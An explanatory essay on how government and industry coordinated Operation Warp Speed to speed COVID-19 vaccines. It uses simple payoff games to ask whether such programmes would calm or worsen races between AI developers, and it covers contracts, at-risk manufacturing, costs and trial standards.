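# Government and industry coordination in urgent technology programmes, and its effect on technology races

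## Two kinds of race and the public role in them

Governments sometimes pay private firms to develop a technology much faster than the market would. The best-known recent case is Operation Warp Speed, through which the United States financed and organised the making of COVID-19 vaccines from May 2020. A new vaccine typically takes ten years to develop. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, put the time for a COVID-19 vaccine at ten months. People at high risk began to receive it in December 2020.

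That success has led people to propose the same method for other problems, such as Alzheimer's disease and removing carbon from the atmosphere. Some technologies, including advanced AI, worry people because competitors are rushing to develop them. If public money and private firms could produce a safe vaccine in under a year, could similar coordination make a dangerous race safer? The difficulty is that Operation Warp Speed existed to make firms go faster, and the usual complaint about a dangerous race is that the competitors already go too fast.

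### Deadlines and rivals

A race can be against a deadline or against a rival. A town that has to finish its flood wall before the spring melt is racing a deadline, and if the crew on the east bank finishes early, nobody on the west bank is worse off. Two ice-cream vans heading for the only parking space on a seafront are racing each other, because whoever arrives first gets the day's customers. Even if both drivers go twice as fast, only one of them can get the space.

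A pandemic is mostly a race against a deadline, while the race for an atomic bomb, a new market or a more capable AI system is mostly a race against a rival. D'Souza and colleagues put both under the heading "time sensitivity". They point out that a COVID-19 vaccine would have lost much of its value after the pandemic, and that the United States might have had to surrender if Nazi Germany had built the bomb first. The planners of Operation Warp Speed took the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, as their model. The comparison is a good guide to organising a hurried project but a misleading guide to danger, because the two kinds of race give competitors quite different reasons to hurry.

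In the pandemic, private firms had too little reason to hurry. D'Souza and colleagues observe that a drug company may get much the same price for a product today as in five years, and that a buyer may be unwilling to pay extra for the protection that vaccination gives to other people. They cite an estimate that vaccine capacity installed early in the pandemic was worth $5,800 per course to the world, while the United States paid at most $40. Public money for speed helped to fill that gap. In a dangerous race between rivals, each competitor has more reason to hurry than the public interest justifies, and public money for speed would add to the excess.

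Real cases mix the two kinds. Vaccine makers were also commercial rivals, and governments competed for doses. A race against a rival may also have no finishing line. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, note that AI development may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, in which case the pressure does not end when somebody "wins".

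### What public money buys

A mission programme is a publicly led effort to produce one defined technology by a deadline, with a large budget and a single command. The flood wall would be a small example, and the Manhattan Project, the Apollo moon landings and Operation Warp Speed are large ones.

Such a programme can give firms public money in two ways. Push funding pays for the work whether or not it succeeds, while pull funding is promised in return for a result. The Center for Global Development's *Can Pull Financing Support Both Climate and Development Goals?* compares pull funding to setting the finishing line and firing the starting gun in a horse race, and push funding to investing in a horse.

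Whether the government pays firms' costs directly (push funding) or rewards success affects how much it spends. In an example from D'Souza and colleagues, two firms each need $1 billion to develop a vaccine and build the capacity to make it. One has a 50 percent chance of success, the other 10 percent. To attract the weaker firm, the reward has to be $10 billion, because that firm has only a one in ten chance of collecting it. If the government offers every successful firm the same reward, its expected cost is 60 percent of $10 billion, or $6 billion. Paying both firms' costs directly would take $2 billion. However, firms that receive push funding may overstate their costs or spend the money on pet projects, whereas firms working for a reward have a strong incentive to finish. Operation Warp Speed used both push funding and rewards.

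### The pressure to go fast

Race dynamics are the pressure on competitors to go faster, or to spend less on safety, because rivals might arrive first. Askell and colleagues describe how the pressure spreads. When one company cuts safety spending to gain speed, its expected place in the race improves and everybody else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut as well.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two forces in a race, the contest and the hazard externality. The contest is the part of a race in which arriving earlier than rivals raises the chance of winning a prize, which for the ice-cream vans is the parking space. The hazard externality is the part of the danger created by one racer's speed that falls on others, so the racer ignores it. A speeding driver takes some account of the risk to himself and his van, but less of the risk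 to people crossing the road.

A small game shows how the two forces combine. Suppose two firms, A and B, are developing the same product, and each must choose to be careful or fast. The first to market earns $100 million and the second earns $20 million (all the numbers here are invented). If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one goes fast, it comes first nine times in ten. Speed also causes accidents. Each firm that goes fast adds an expected loss of $15 million to itself and $15 million to the other firm, for example because customers stop trusting the product whoever made it.

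Two careful firms then expect 60 each, halfway between 100 and 20. If one firm goes fast and the other is careful, the fast firm expects 92 from the market less 15 for accidents, or 77, and the careful firm expects 28 less 15, or 13. If both go fast, the odds are even again, but each firm bears two lots of accident losses and so expects 60 less 30, or 30.

| A's payoff, B's payoff | B careful | B fast |
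|---|---|---|
| A careful | 60, 60 | 13, 77 |
| A fast | 77, 13 | 30, 30 |

If B is careful, A gets 60 by being careful and 77 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 13 by being careful and 30 by going fast. Either way A gains 17 by going fast, and so does B. Both therefore go fast and get 30 each, though both would have preferred 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply a similar game to two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace towards AI able to replace human thought in most tasks. They show how both countries can get stuck because neither can change course alone without losing, even though both would gain by changing together.

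A gains 17, which is 32 from better odds in the contest minus 15 in accident losses that A bears itself. B loses 47. These figures exclude effects on people outside the two firms. If each fast firm also does those people an expected 40 of harm, the total for everyone falls from 120 when both firms are careful to minus 20 when both are fast, but neither firm's best choice changes.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help competitors to cooperate. Four correspond to cells of the table: a high shared gain from cooperating (the 60), a small loss for a firm that is careful when the other is not (the 13), a small gain from going fast when the other is careful (the 77) and a high shared loss when neither cooperates (the 30). The fifth is trust, which does not help in this game. A does better by going fast even when it is certain that B will be careful, so somebody has to change the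 payoffs before the firms will cooperate.

### Changing one payoff

A government could fine a firm 20 for going fast, or pay a firm 20 for being careful. It could also leave the total prize at 120 but arrange for the runner-up to get more of it, for instance by ordering from both firms, so that the first earns 75 and the second 45. In each case A's expected payoffs become:

| | Both careful | A fast, B careful | A careful, B fast | Both fast |
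|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 77 | 13 | 30 |
| Fine of 20 for going fast | 60 | 57 | 13 | 10 |
| Payment of 20 for being careful | 80 | 77 | 33 | 30 |
| Prize split 75 and 45 | 60 | 57 | 33 | 30 |

All three changes turn a gain of 17 from going fast into a loss of 3, whatever B does, so both firms choose to be careful. The payment costs the public 40, the fine raises nothing if it works, and the split prize moves money between the firms.

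Some subsidies do not help. A push grant of 20 to each firm, whatever its pace, adds 20 to every payoff, so it changes no decision. A pull bonus of 50 for whichever firm finishes first makes matters worse, because the gain from going fast rises from 17 to 37.

The fine must also apply to both firms. If it applies to A alone, A becomes careful, B stays fast, and A ends up with 13. This is the difference between unilateral restraint, in which one competitor slows down without any assurance that the others will, and a common rule, which binds every competitor at once to a limit on speed or a safety duty.

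One inequality covers all these cases. A firm goes fast when

$$0.4\,(F - S) > h + qp$$

where *F* and *S* are the prizes for first and second place, *h* is the harm that the firm's speed does to itself, *p* is the penalty for going fast and *q* is the chance that an inspector notices. The 0.4 is the improvement in the odds of coming first, from 50 to 90 percent or from 10 to 50. At the start the left side is 32 and the right side 15.

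### Three tests of whether speed is dangerous

Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, in a review that de Neufville summarised for the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, accept that AI races could bring useful technology sooner, but they think the danger comes from developers rushing to be first. Whether a race is dangerous depends largely on who bears the harm, whether second place is worth anything, and whether an outside body can test for safety. Each of these factors corresponds to a term in the inequality.

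The size of *h* depends on who bears the harm. If it rises from 15 to 35, both firms become careful without any government involvement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result in a much richer model, in which two firms adjust their speed continuously and a disaster would end the profits of both. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, and there expectations about the other firm do matter. But the firms in that model care only about their own lost profits, so a danger that falls entirely on outsiders would not restrain them.

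If the racers bear very little of the harm, they may not regret racing. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both are unsafe and 1 each if both are safe. A payoff scheme from *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives the same figures when the players share a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, an unsafe player is one and a half times as fast as a safe one, and a safe player gives up 1 for safety. The risk of losing everything builds up with unsafe play, and the players face a dilemma only once it passes about 13 percent, because below that both do better by racing than by both playing safe.

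Products often harm people who never bought them. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for AI in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts. The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable, and gave developers and governing bodies the most responsibility for dealing with the risks. They also rated competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities as the most severe of 24 risks, both at 3.49 out of 5. These results are averages of opinion and do not measure how often the harms occur.

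The value of second place determines the gap between *F* and *S*. In the game above, going fast is no longer worthwhile once that gap falls below 37.5. Operation Warp Speed promised every firm it funded a payment per dose on authorisation, so a firm could come second and still sell its vaccine. Second place can also be valuable without government involvement. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that companies are less likely to cut safety to be first when the advantage of being first is weak. Rivals may also be able to share a prize by agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader hands over other discoveries in return.

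Competitors' beliefs about the value of second place matter as much as its actual value, because those who believe it is worthless will race as if it were, even if they are mistaken. The American government titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the AI Race", and the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* objects that such language turns innovation into a contest that only one side can win.

Outside testing determines *q*, the probability that the inspector catches a fast firm. A fine of 20 works only if that probability is above 85 percent. If it is 50 percent, the fine has to exceed 34. Drug companies also gain from arriving early, yet they seldom compete by skimping on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and the market have penalised them for their failures. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, stress the approval process,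 which requires extensive safety testing before a drug goes on sale. They judged that most uses of AI faced little or nothing comparable.

The difficulty is partly technical. Neural networks are hard to interpret, and nobody can test every possible input, so experts may not agree on whether a system is safe. Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Safety testing also does not limit speed by itself. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but, as Gan points out, leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes.

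## How Operation Warp Speed bought time with public money

A new vaccine usually takes ten years, and much of that time is spent waiting. A company tries its vaccine on a few dozen people, studies the results, decides whether a bigger trial is worth the money, and builds a factory only when approval looks likely. Two vaccine companies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that they take one step at a time partly to limit their financial risk, because every stage is expensive, especially the later ones (GAO, *Operation Warp Speed*, 2021).

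Operation Warp Speed moved much of that risk to the taxpayer. A firm spending its own money has good reason to wait for trial results before it builds a factory. If the government pays, the firm can build during the trial, so construction no longer adds months to the total time.

### Who was in charge

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. HHS's official fact sheet, *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, gives the goal as 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, enough for 150 million people at two doses each, with the first doses available by January 2021. *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed* (Robertson and Wu, 2023) gives the goal as 300 million doses distributed by January, which is a much harder target.

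In *A founding member of Operation Warp Speed's advice to the Biden administration* (Washington Examiner, 2021), Adam Boehler writes that some planners first imagined the government controlling the whole effort, but they soon decided that drug companies would be quicker than any federal agency. So the companies developed and made the vaccines, while officials handled money, supplies and delivery. Three of the four people Boehler's team interviewed to lead the effort said that nobody could produce a safe and highly effective vaccine in under a year.

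Moncef Slaoui, who had run the vaccine division at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), thought the goal was difficult but possible and became the programme's scientific head. General Gustave Perna of the US Army ran operations. According to D'Souza and colleagues, the two men could make most decisions without asking permission and could coordinate work across agencies. The Institute for Progress' *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) explains that the programme's board could also act without clearance from the White House.

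Each vaccine had its own coordination team of specialists from government and industry, which stayed with the product from development to distribution. Every federal agency except the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug regulator, had to inform the team's leader before contacting the manufacturer. The programme also stationed officers in the factories to report problems. A firm short of a part could therefore go to one team that understood its business instead of contacting several departments.

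### Six vaccines and their contracts

More than 100 COVID-19 vaccines were in development by May 2020. HHS had picked 14 and planned to narrow them to about seven. It looked for early evidence of safety and effectiveness, a large trial that could start between July and November, and a manufacturing process that could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

The programme eventually backed six vaccines, two on each of three technologies. The Moderna and Pfizer vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making the spike protein on the surface of the coronavirus. The body's cells make the protein and the immune system learns to recognise it. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used a viral vector, a harmless virus that takes similar instructions into the cell. Novavax and a partnership of Sanofi and GSK used the spike protein itself. Only the protein method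 had already produced vaccines licensed in the United States.

Ordinary federal purchasing rules are cumbersome, so officials mostly used "other transaction" agreements, which let them negotiate terms with companies to suit the project. GAO counted about $8.8 billion in such agreements, out of roughly $13 billion the two departments had committed by the end of 2020.

The main tool was the advance purchase agreement, a contract to buy a product before it exists or has approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) lists the orders as they stood on 1 March 2021. The last column is the value of each order divided by the number of doses.

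| Company | Technology | Doses ordered | Value of order | Separate development money | Order value per dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | 300 million | $5.97 billion | none | $19.90 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 300 million | $4.94 billion | $954 million | $16.47 |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | viral vector | 300 million | $1.2 billion | none | $4.00 |
| Johnson & Johnson | viral vector | 100 million | $1 billion | $456 million | $10.00 |
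| Novavax | protein | 100 million | $1.6 billion | none | $16.00 |
| Sanofi/GSK | protein | 100 million | $2.04 billion | $31 million | $20.40 |

The orders total $16.75 billion and the development money $1.44 billion, about $18.2 billion together. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine needed only one dose per person, so a full course cost $10, compared with nearly $40 for Pfizer's.

An order for doses works as pull funding if the company bears the loss when the vaccine fails, and as push funding if the government does. Pfizer had to win authorisation before it could deliver any doses. According to the Institute for Progress, the other five contracts committed the government to buying doses even if the FDA never authorised them, but D'Souza and colleagues describe all six orders as payable on authorisation. HHS's description of the Novavax deal supports the Institute's account, because the government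 paid for the manufacturing and would own the resulting doses.

This may also explain a disagreement over which firms took push funding. D'Souza and colleagues name Pfizer as the only one that did not, while the Congressional Research Service lists AstraZeneca and Novavax with Pfizer as firms that only sold doses. If the government has to pay for Novavax's doses whether or not they turn out to be usable, it is in effect paying for the work.

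Push funding has an advantage when the buyer is in a hurry, because a buyer who pays for the work can ask the firm to start building now. A buyer who pays only for doses has to write dates into the contract, or the firm can save money by building a small plant and delivering slowly. But bonuses and penalties tied to dates expose firms to delays they cannot control, and investors charge more for taking that risk. Based on an economic model that D'Souza and colleagues draw on heavily, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) recommended that governments cover about 85 percent of a firm's costs and let it earn the remaining 15 percent through sales, so the firm would still lose something if it failed.

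### Building before the results

At-risk manufacturing means building capacity or making stock before anyone knows whether the product works. Suppose a factory costs $500 million and takes six months to build, and the vaccine has a one-in-five chance of approval (the numbers are invented). Building early wastes the $500 million four times out of five, an expected loss of $400 million. The fifth time, the doses arrive six months sooner. Building early therefore makes sense only if those six months are worth more than $2 billion to whoever is paying. A drug company may well decide to wait, but for a country in a pandemic, six months can be worth far more than $2 billion.

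HHS described the approach as raising the financial risk but not the product risk, because trials still had to show that a vaccine was safe and effective before anyone outside the trials received it. If the trials failed, the government would be left with useless stock. To limit the waste, it bought some production capacity that was not tied to any one vaccine. It paid Emergent BioSolutions about $628 million, and Texas A&M University and Fujifilm about $265 million, for capacity it planned to use for whichever vaccine succeeded, where the technology allowed. It also gave the glass maker Corning $204 million so that it could make an extra 164 million vials a year.

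Even with public money, manufacturing capacity and materials were scarce. Most existing vaccine factories were already busy, and too few plants could fill and seal vials. One manufacturer told GAO that it was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week.

Officials used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine makers priority with their suppliers. The law lets the government attach a priority rating to a contract, and the supplier must then fill that order ahead of unrated ones if it could not otherwise deliver on time. By December 2020 officials had rated 18 supply contracts. Another customer then has to wait longer, because a rating does not increase the supply of tubing or chemicals. Robertson and Wu advise governments to use the power sparingly.

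Other measures did add to supply. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw seven agreements to expand capacity, the State Department sped up visas for engineers who could install foreign equipment, and the Defense Department lent 16 people to check quality at two plants. Specialists also listed the supplies that all six vaccines needed, so officials could deal with a shortage before it stopped several production lines at once.

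### Choosing vaccines that would not fail together

If the government had backed only one vaccine, the programme would have depended on that vaccine working. Historically, fewer than 7 percent of vaccines sponsored outside the drug industry have gone from development to a licence. Backing several improves the odds that at least one will succeed, but by less if they are likely to fail for the same reason.

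D’Souza and colleagues illustrate this with a list of 20 promising vaccines and the chances of success that the model by Ahuja and colleagues gives them. Four of the 20 had the best individual odds, at 28.8 percent each. If their failures were independent, like four separate rolls of the dice, the chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1-(1-0.288)^4 = 0.743$$

or 74.3 percent. But three of the four used the same technology, an inactivated (killed) virus. If killed virus turned out not to protect people against COVID-19, all three would fail together. Once the model allows for this, the chance of at least one success drops to 63.1 percent.

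A simplified version shows where the missing 11 points go. Suppose there is an even chance that the killed-virus method suits this disease, and that each vaccine using it then has a 57.6 percent chance of working. One such vaccine succeeds half of 57.6 percent of the time, which is 28.8 percent, as before. With three, the chance of at least one success is

$$0.5 \times (1-0.424^3) = 0.46$$

or 46 percent, whereas three independent vaccines would give 64 percent. However many killed-virus vaccines the government adds, it can never get past 50 percent, because half the time none of them works.

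In the full model, replacing one of the three killed-virus vaccines with the best mRNA vaccine raises the chance of at least one success from 63.1 to 65.8 percent, since the mRNA vaccine can succeed even if the killed-virus method fails. This holds even though the mRNA vaccine has only a 21.6 percent chance of success, a low figure because no mRNA vaccine had ever been licensed. If all failures were independent, the swap would lower the chance of at least one success from 74.3 to 71.7 percent.

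Drug companies left to themselves may not spread out in this way. D'Souza and colleagues apply an argument by the economists Hopenhayn and Squintani, who found that researchers tend to crowd into the most promising areas. Each firm prefers the method with the best odds and ignores that it is partly duplicating others' work. A public buyer must consider the chance that any firm succeeds, so it has a reason to pay for a less popular method.

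Trying the vaccines one after another and stopping at the first success would have cost the government less but could have taken longer. If each attempt takes a year, trying four in sequence takes four years, while trying any number side by side takes one.

Operation Warp Speed's six included no killed-virus vaccines, so the calculation supports the idea behind its choice, though it doesn't produce the same six. The best six from the list give a 74.5 percent chance of at least one success, which leaves about one chance in four that all six fail. These probabilities are estimates. Some experts put the odds for mRNA close to zero, and then both mRNA vaccines worked. Those successes suggest the sceptics were wrong, but one pandemic is too little evidence to tell whether the 21.6 percent estimate was about right or far too low.

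### Moderna, Pfizer and earlier research

Moderna took public money for development and Pfizer did not, so the two firms offer a rough test of what the money achieved.

HHS offered Moderna up to $483 million for vaccine development in April 2020 and another $472 million in July, about $955 million in total. In August the government ordered 100 million doses for up to $1.5 billion. A second order in December brought the total, including development, to $4.1 billion for 200 million doses, and by March 2021 it had reached $5.89 billion for 300 million. Pfizer signed its first contract on 22 July 2020, for 100 million doses at up to $1.95 billion. The government would receive those doses only if the FDA authorised the vaccine.

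Pfizer and Moderna both began their large trials on 27 July. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Pfizer, which paid for its own development, was therefore no slower than Moderna, which received nearly a billion dollars of public money for development.

Pfizer was large enough to pay for a large trial itself, but Moderna might not have managed without public money. It was much smaller, and D’Souza and colleagues point out that such a firm may be unable to raise enough capital quickly for both a large trial and factories. Money did not guarantee speed, however. Sanofi and GSK were also large firms, had an order worth about $2 billion and used a proven technology, yet at the end of January 2021 theirs was the only one of the six vaccines that had not started its large trial.

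The comparison also does not test the rest of the programme, because Pfizer too had a guaranteed buyer and a coordination team. The Institute for Progress argues that firms would have invested more slowly without guarantees. This is plausible, but nobody could observe the same firms in the same pandemic without guarantees. D'Souza and Stapp work at the Institute, which also funded their co-author Snyder's work on the project, so the favourable verdicts in the two publications are not independent.

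Some of the speed came from work done before the programme existed. Scientists made the coronavirus's genetic sequence public on 10 January 2020. Moderna was testing its vaccine on people by 16 March, a month before the $483 million award and two months before the launch of Operation Warp Speed. It had developed the vaccine with scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Firms could also build on a decade of publicly funded research into coronaviruses and ways of delivering mRNA. The review *How Did We Get Here* traces the history to the discovery of mRNA at the Pasteur Institute in 1961. French government scientists produced the first mRNA vaccines in 1993.

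Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, examined how much this preparation mattered. He compared the publications, patents and clinical trials of Moderna and of BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner, with those of a Japanese company that did not manage to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. Moderna and BioNTech had spent years studying the technology and testing it against other diseases. Okuyama concludes that this experience and government support both contributed to their speed. The comparison cannot show how much each contributed, because it covers only three companies, supported by different governments.

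The timing suggests that earlier research and the firms' own work produced vaccines ready for testing, and that Operation Warp Speed had little to do with their design. The programme probably helped Moderna complete its large trial on time. Its clearest contribution was to manufacturing, where it paid for capacity and supplies months before any firm knew whether it had a product to sell.

### What it cost and what it achieved

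Estimates of the programme's cost vary with the date and what they include. The usual figure is $18 billion, which D'Souza and colleagues attribute to the Congressional Research Service. The Service's list gives no total, but its vaccine contracts add up to about $18.2 billion, and needles, syringes and vials add nearly $1 billion more. The Institute for Progress uses $13 billion, which matches the amount committed by the end of 2020. Robert Kadlec, who helped to design the programme, and Paul Mango, one of its leaders, suggest a cost of between $26 billion and $30 billion.

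The first Americans outside the trials received a vaccine on 14 December 2020, so the programme met its deadline for first doses. The United States eventually authorised four of the six vaccines: the two mRNA vaccines, Johnson & Johnson's and one of the protein vaccines.

Production fell behind, and by 31 January 2021 Moderna and Pfizer had released 63.7 million doses to the government, according to GAO. This was 32 percent of the 200 million doses they had together contracted to supply by the end of March. D'Souza and colleagues cite the same GAO report but give the target as 200 million from each firm. HHS's fact sheet supports GAO's lower figure, because it schedules delivery of Moderna's second 100 million doses through the end of June.

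Vaccinations lagged behind the release of doses to the government. *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts* records that 31 million doses had arrived by mid-January, but health workers had given only 12 million. At that point, making vaccine faster would not have helped much unless the states could also give it faster.

The estimated benefits are very large. D'Souza and colleagues cite Steele and colleagues (2022), who calculated that the vaccines prevented 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospital admissions in the United States in their first ten months. Any such figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened without vaccines. This one covers only vaccinated people, not those they might otherwise have infected. At $11.3 million per life, an official figure for valuing a reduced risk of death, the lives saved alone are worth $2.7 trillion. The Institute for Progress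 gives 140,000 lives saved, which does not contradict the figure of 235,000 because it covers only the period up to May 2021.

Another popular comparison sets the cost against $26 billion of harm per day. Baker and colleagues derived that figure from a forecast by Cutler and Summers that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion in deaths, illness and lost output. The daily figure implies a pandemic of about 615 days. At that rate, $18 billion equals less than 17 hours of harm, and $30 billion equals 28 hours. But the daily figure is an average taken from a forecast, and the harm continued after the first vaccine arrived.

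Both comparisons give the programme too much credit because they measure the value of having vaccines at all. Without Operation Warp Speed, there would still have been vaccines, but later and in smaller numbers. A fairer comparison is between the programme's cost and the value of the time it saved. Ahuja and colleagues estimated that having the programme's manufacturing capacity three months earlier reduced the harm to the United States by $390 billion, which is 13 times the highest estimate of the cost and more than 21 times the usual one. If each week was worth about the same, saving a single week would have covered even the highest estimate of $30 billion. However, the three months are an assumption, and the true number of weeks saved is uncertain.

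### Whether it was too small

In May 2020 the economists Athey, Kremer, Snyder and Tabarrok urged the United States to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 vaccines. Operation Warp Speed spent about a quarter of that on six.

They argue that spending $10 billion too much wastes $10 billion, but spending $10 billion too little may mean having no vaccine, which could cost trillions. Funding all 20 vaccines on the list instead of only the best six would cost another $52 billion and raise the chance of at least one success from 74.5 to 87.3 percent. That 12.8-point gain is worth the extra money if a successful vaccine is worth at least $406 billion. At $26 billion a day, the pandemic did that much harm in 16 days.

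The last few vaccine candidates add little to the chance of success. The twentieth adds only 0.2 percentage points, but that is still worth $2 billion for every trillion dollars of harm that a vaccine would prevent.

Ahuja and colleagues also wanted more factories, and put the best amount of capacity at about twice what the programme installed. Having that capacity three months early would have been worth $560 billion to the United States, compared with $390 billion for the installed amount. The second half of the capacity adds less than the first, but the extra $170 billion would still pay for many factories.

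The main difficulty with this argument is that the programme's suppliers were already short of chemicals, vials and trained staff, and money could not fix every shortage at once. Fourteen more vaccines would have competed with the first six for these supplies and workers, and might have slowed the ones that worked. This objection is strongest for the first few months. Over a year, suppliers can train people and build new lines, as Corning did for glass vials, and a larger order in May 2020 would have given them a reason to start sooner.

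A bigger programme could also have aimed at a better vaccine. Officials knew that the virus might mutate, but they chose not to pursue vaccines designed to cope with new variants. D'Souza and colleagues tentatively defend the choice, because a more ambitious design might have delayed the first doses or failed. They point to simulations in which using smaller doses to vaccinate more people quickly saved lives, even if each dose was considerably less effective.

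### Public risk and private profit

In 2023 Moderna's head, Stéphane Bancel, had to explain to a Senate committee why the company planned to raise the price of its vaccine by nearly 400 percent. *If Left Unchecked* (Ramachandran, 2023) argues that government scientists and billions of taxpayer dollars went into the vaccine, and that the government should step in earlier to secure accountability for public investment in research. Ramachandran fears that the new price will become the starting point for further rises.

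The contracts partly support this complaint. The government ordered 300 million doses each from Moderna and Pfizer, and Moderna's cost $1.03 billion less. The government had also given Moderna $954 million for development. Measured against Pfizer's price, taxpayers recovered that money through cheaper doses but received almost no compensation for the risk that the vaccine would fail. At the model's 21.6 percent chance of success, an investor who put up $954 million would need about $4.4 billion from a success to break even on average. Pfizer's price is an imperfect benchmark because the two firms had different costs and Pfizer could also hope to sell its vaccine to other countries.

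One reply is that the government was trying to end a pandemic, not to make a profit. If a week's delay cost the country about $30 billion, two weeks spent negotiating a share of Moderna's future income could have lost far more than the whole $4.4 billion. Pfizer turned down the initial development money, and strict conditions might have led other firms to do the same.

Paying costs directly can also keep profits down. In the earlier example of two firms, the reward that attracted the weaker firm also paid $10 billion to the stronger one, which would have taken part for $2 billion. Direct funding avoids that $8 billion windfall.

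These replies justify paying generously during the emergency, but they are weaker as a defence of prices in 2023, when speed mattered less. The government could have asked in 2020 for a limit on what Moderna charged after the emergency. Such a clause might have taken time to negotiate, but it would not have delayed any trial or factory. Moderna would also have found it harder to refuse than Pfizer, because it needed the money more.

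## How vaccine testing stayed strict under time pressure

Building a factory early risks only money, but hurrying a trial can also endanger people, including the millions who are healthy when they receive the vaccine. The first COVID-19 vaccine nevertheless went from a published genetic sequence to American authorisation in eleven months, mainly because the companies overlapped steps they normally take one after another and cut the waiting in between.

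### Overlapping phases

Researchers test a new vaccine on cells and animals and then in three phases of human trials. As GAO describes the usual sequence, phase 1 checks basic safety and dose in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs of effectiveness and common side effects in a few dozen to several hundred people. Phase 3 gathers firmer evidence on effectiveness and side effects in several hundred to several thousand people.

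| Step | Usual practice | COVID-19 vaccines | Who bore the added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before human trials | At least half the companies began human trials before finishing some of them | Volunteers |
| Phase 1 | Mostly over before phase 3 | Early results first, then phase 3 while phase 1 continued | Mostly funders |
| Review between phases 2 and 3 | Six months at one company | Three weeks at the same company | Mostly funders |
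| Phase 3 | Up to several thousand people | About 30,000 people or more | Nobody |
| Large-scale manufacturing | After good trial results | During the trials | Funders |
| Follow-up before the FDA's decision | At least six months, for a licence | A median of at least two months, for emergency use | The public |

The company that cut its review to three weeks saved more than five months at that step. All five companies that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before phase 1 was complete, but each already had early safety and antibody results. Phase 1 continues long after the injections because researchers keep following the volunteers.

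D'Souza and colleagues write that overlapping the steps added financial risk without compromising safety. This is mostly right, but volunteers did take on some extra risk, because companies filled gaps in the animal studies with results from similar vaccines. One company could cite more than ten animal toxicology studies of vaccines made in the same way, none of which had raised a safety concern. Another had no time to find the smallest dose that worked, and accepted that it might be giving people more than they needed.

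### Trials that companies could not make easier

A firm in a hurry might choose an easy test if it could set its own endpoint, the event that researchers count in a trial. For example, a vaccine that prevents symptoms but not infection will look poor in a trial that counts every infection and excellent in one that counts only people with symptoms.

Operation Warp Speed had a federal network, conceived in April 2020, to run large trials of several vaccines. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes how the network used harmonised protocols and standardised laboratories so that scientists could compare the vaccines. Operation Warp Speed also worked with the companies and the FDA to harmonise the trials' endpoints, which were similar but not identical. Pfizer, which ran its own trial, counted illness starting at least seven days after the second dose, while Moderna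 waited fourteen.

The trials were also very large. Pfizer planned for 30,000 people, then enlarged its trial. It enrolled 43,548 at 152 sites, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*. Moderna's trial had 30,000, according to *mRNA-Based Vaccine for COVID-19*. The University of Oxford (2020) expected AstraZeneca's trials of the Oxford vaccine to enrol up to 50,000 people worldwide.

A larger trial costs more, but it can finish sooner and provide better evidence. Researchers give half the participants a placebo, an injection with no vaccine in it, and wait for people to fall ill. Suppose one unvaccinated participant in 1,000 catches COVID-19 each week (an invented rate). A placebo group of 1,500 would take 100 weeks to produce 150 cases, while a group of 15,000 would take ten.

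In Pfizer's trial, 162 people who received the placebo fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 8 who received the vaccine. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine prevented 95 percent of cases. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* gives the range of uncertainty as 90.3 to 97.6 percent.

During such a trial, the participants and the researchers who assess them do not know who received the vaccine. This keeps the count unbiased, but it also makes a pattern of side effects harder to notice. A monitoring board of independent experts can therefore see who received the vaccine and recommend a halt. The National Institutes of Health convened one board for the government-backed trials except Pfizer's, which had its own. The company normally decides whether to follow a board's recommendation, but the FDA can order the company to stop a trial.

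### The standard for emergency use

In an emergency, the FDA can authorise a product before there is enough evidence for a full licence. The law requires only that the product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that there is no adequate approved alternative.

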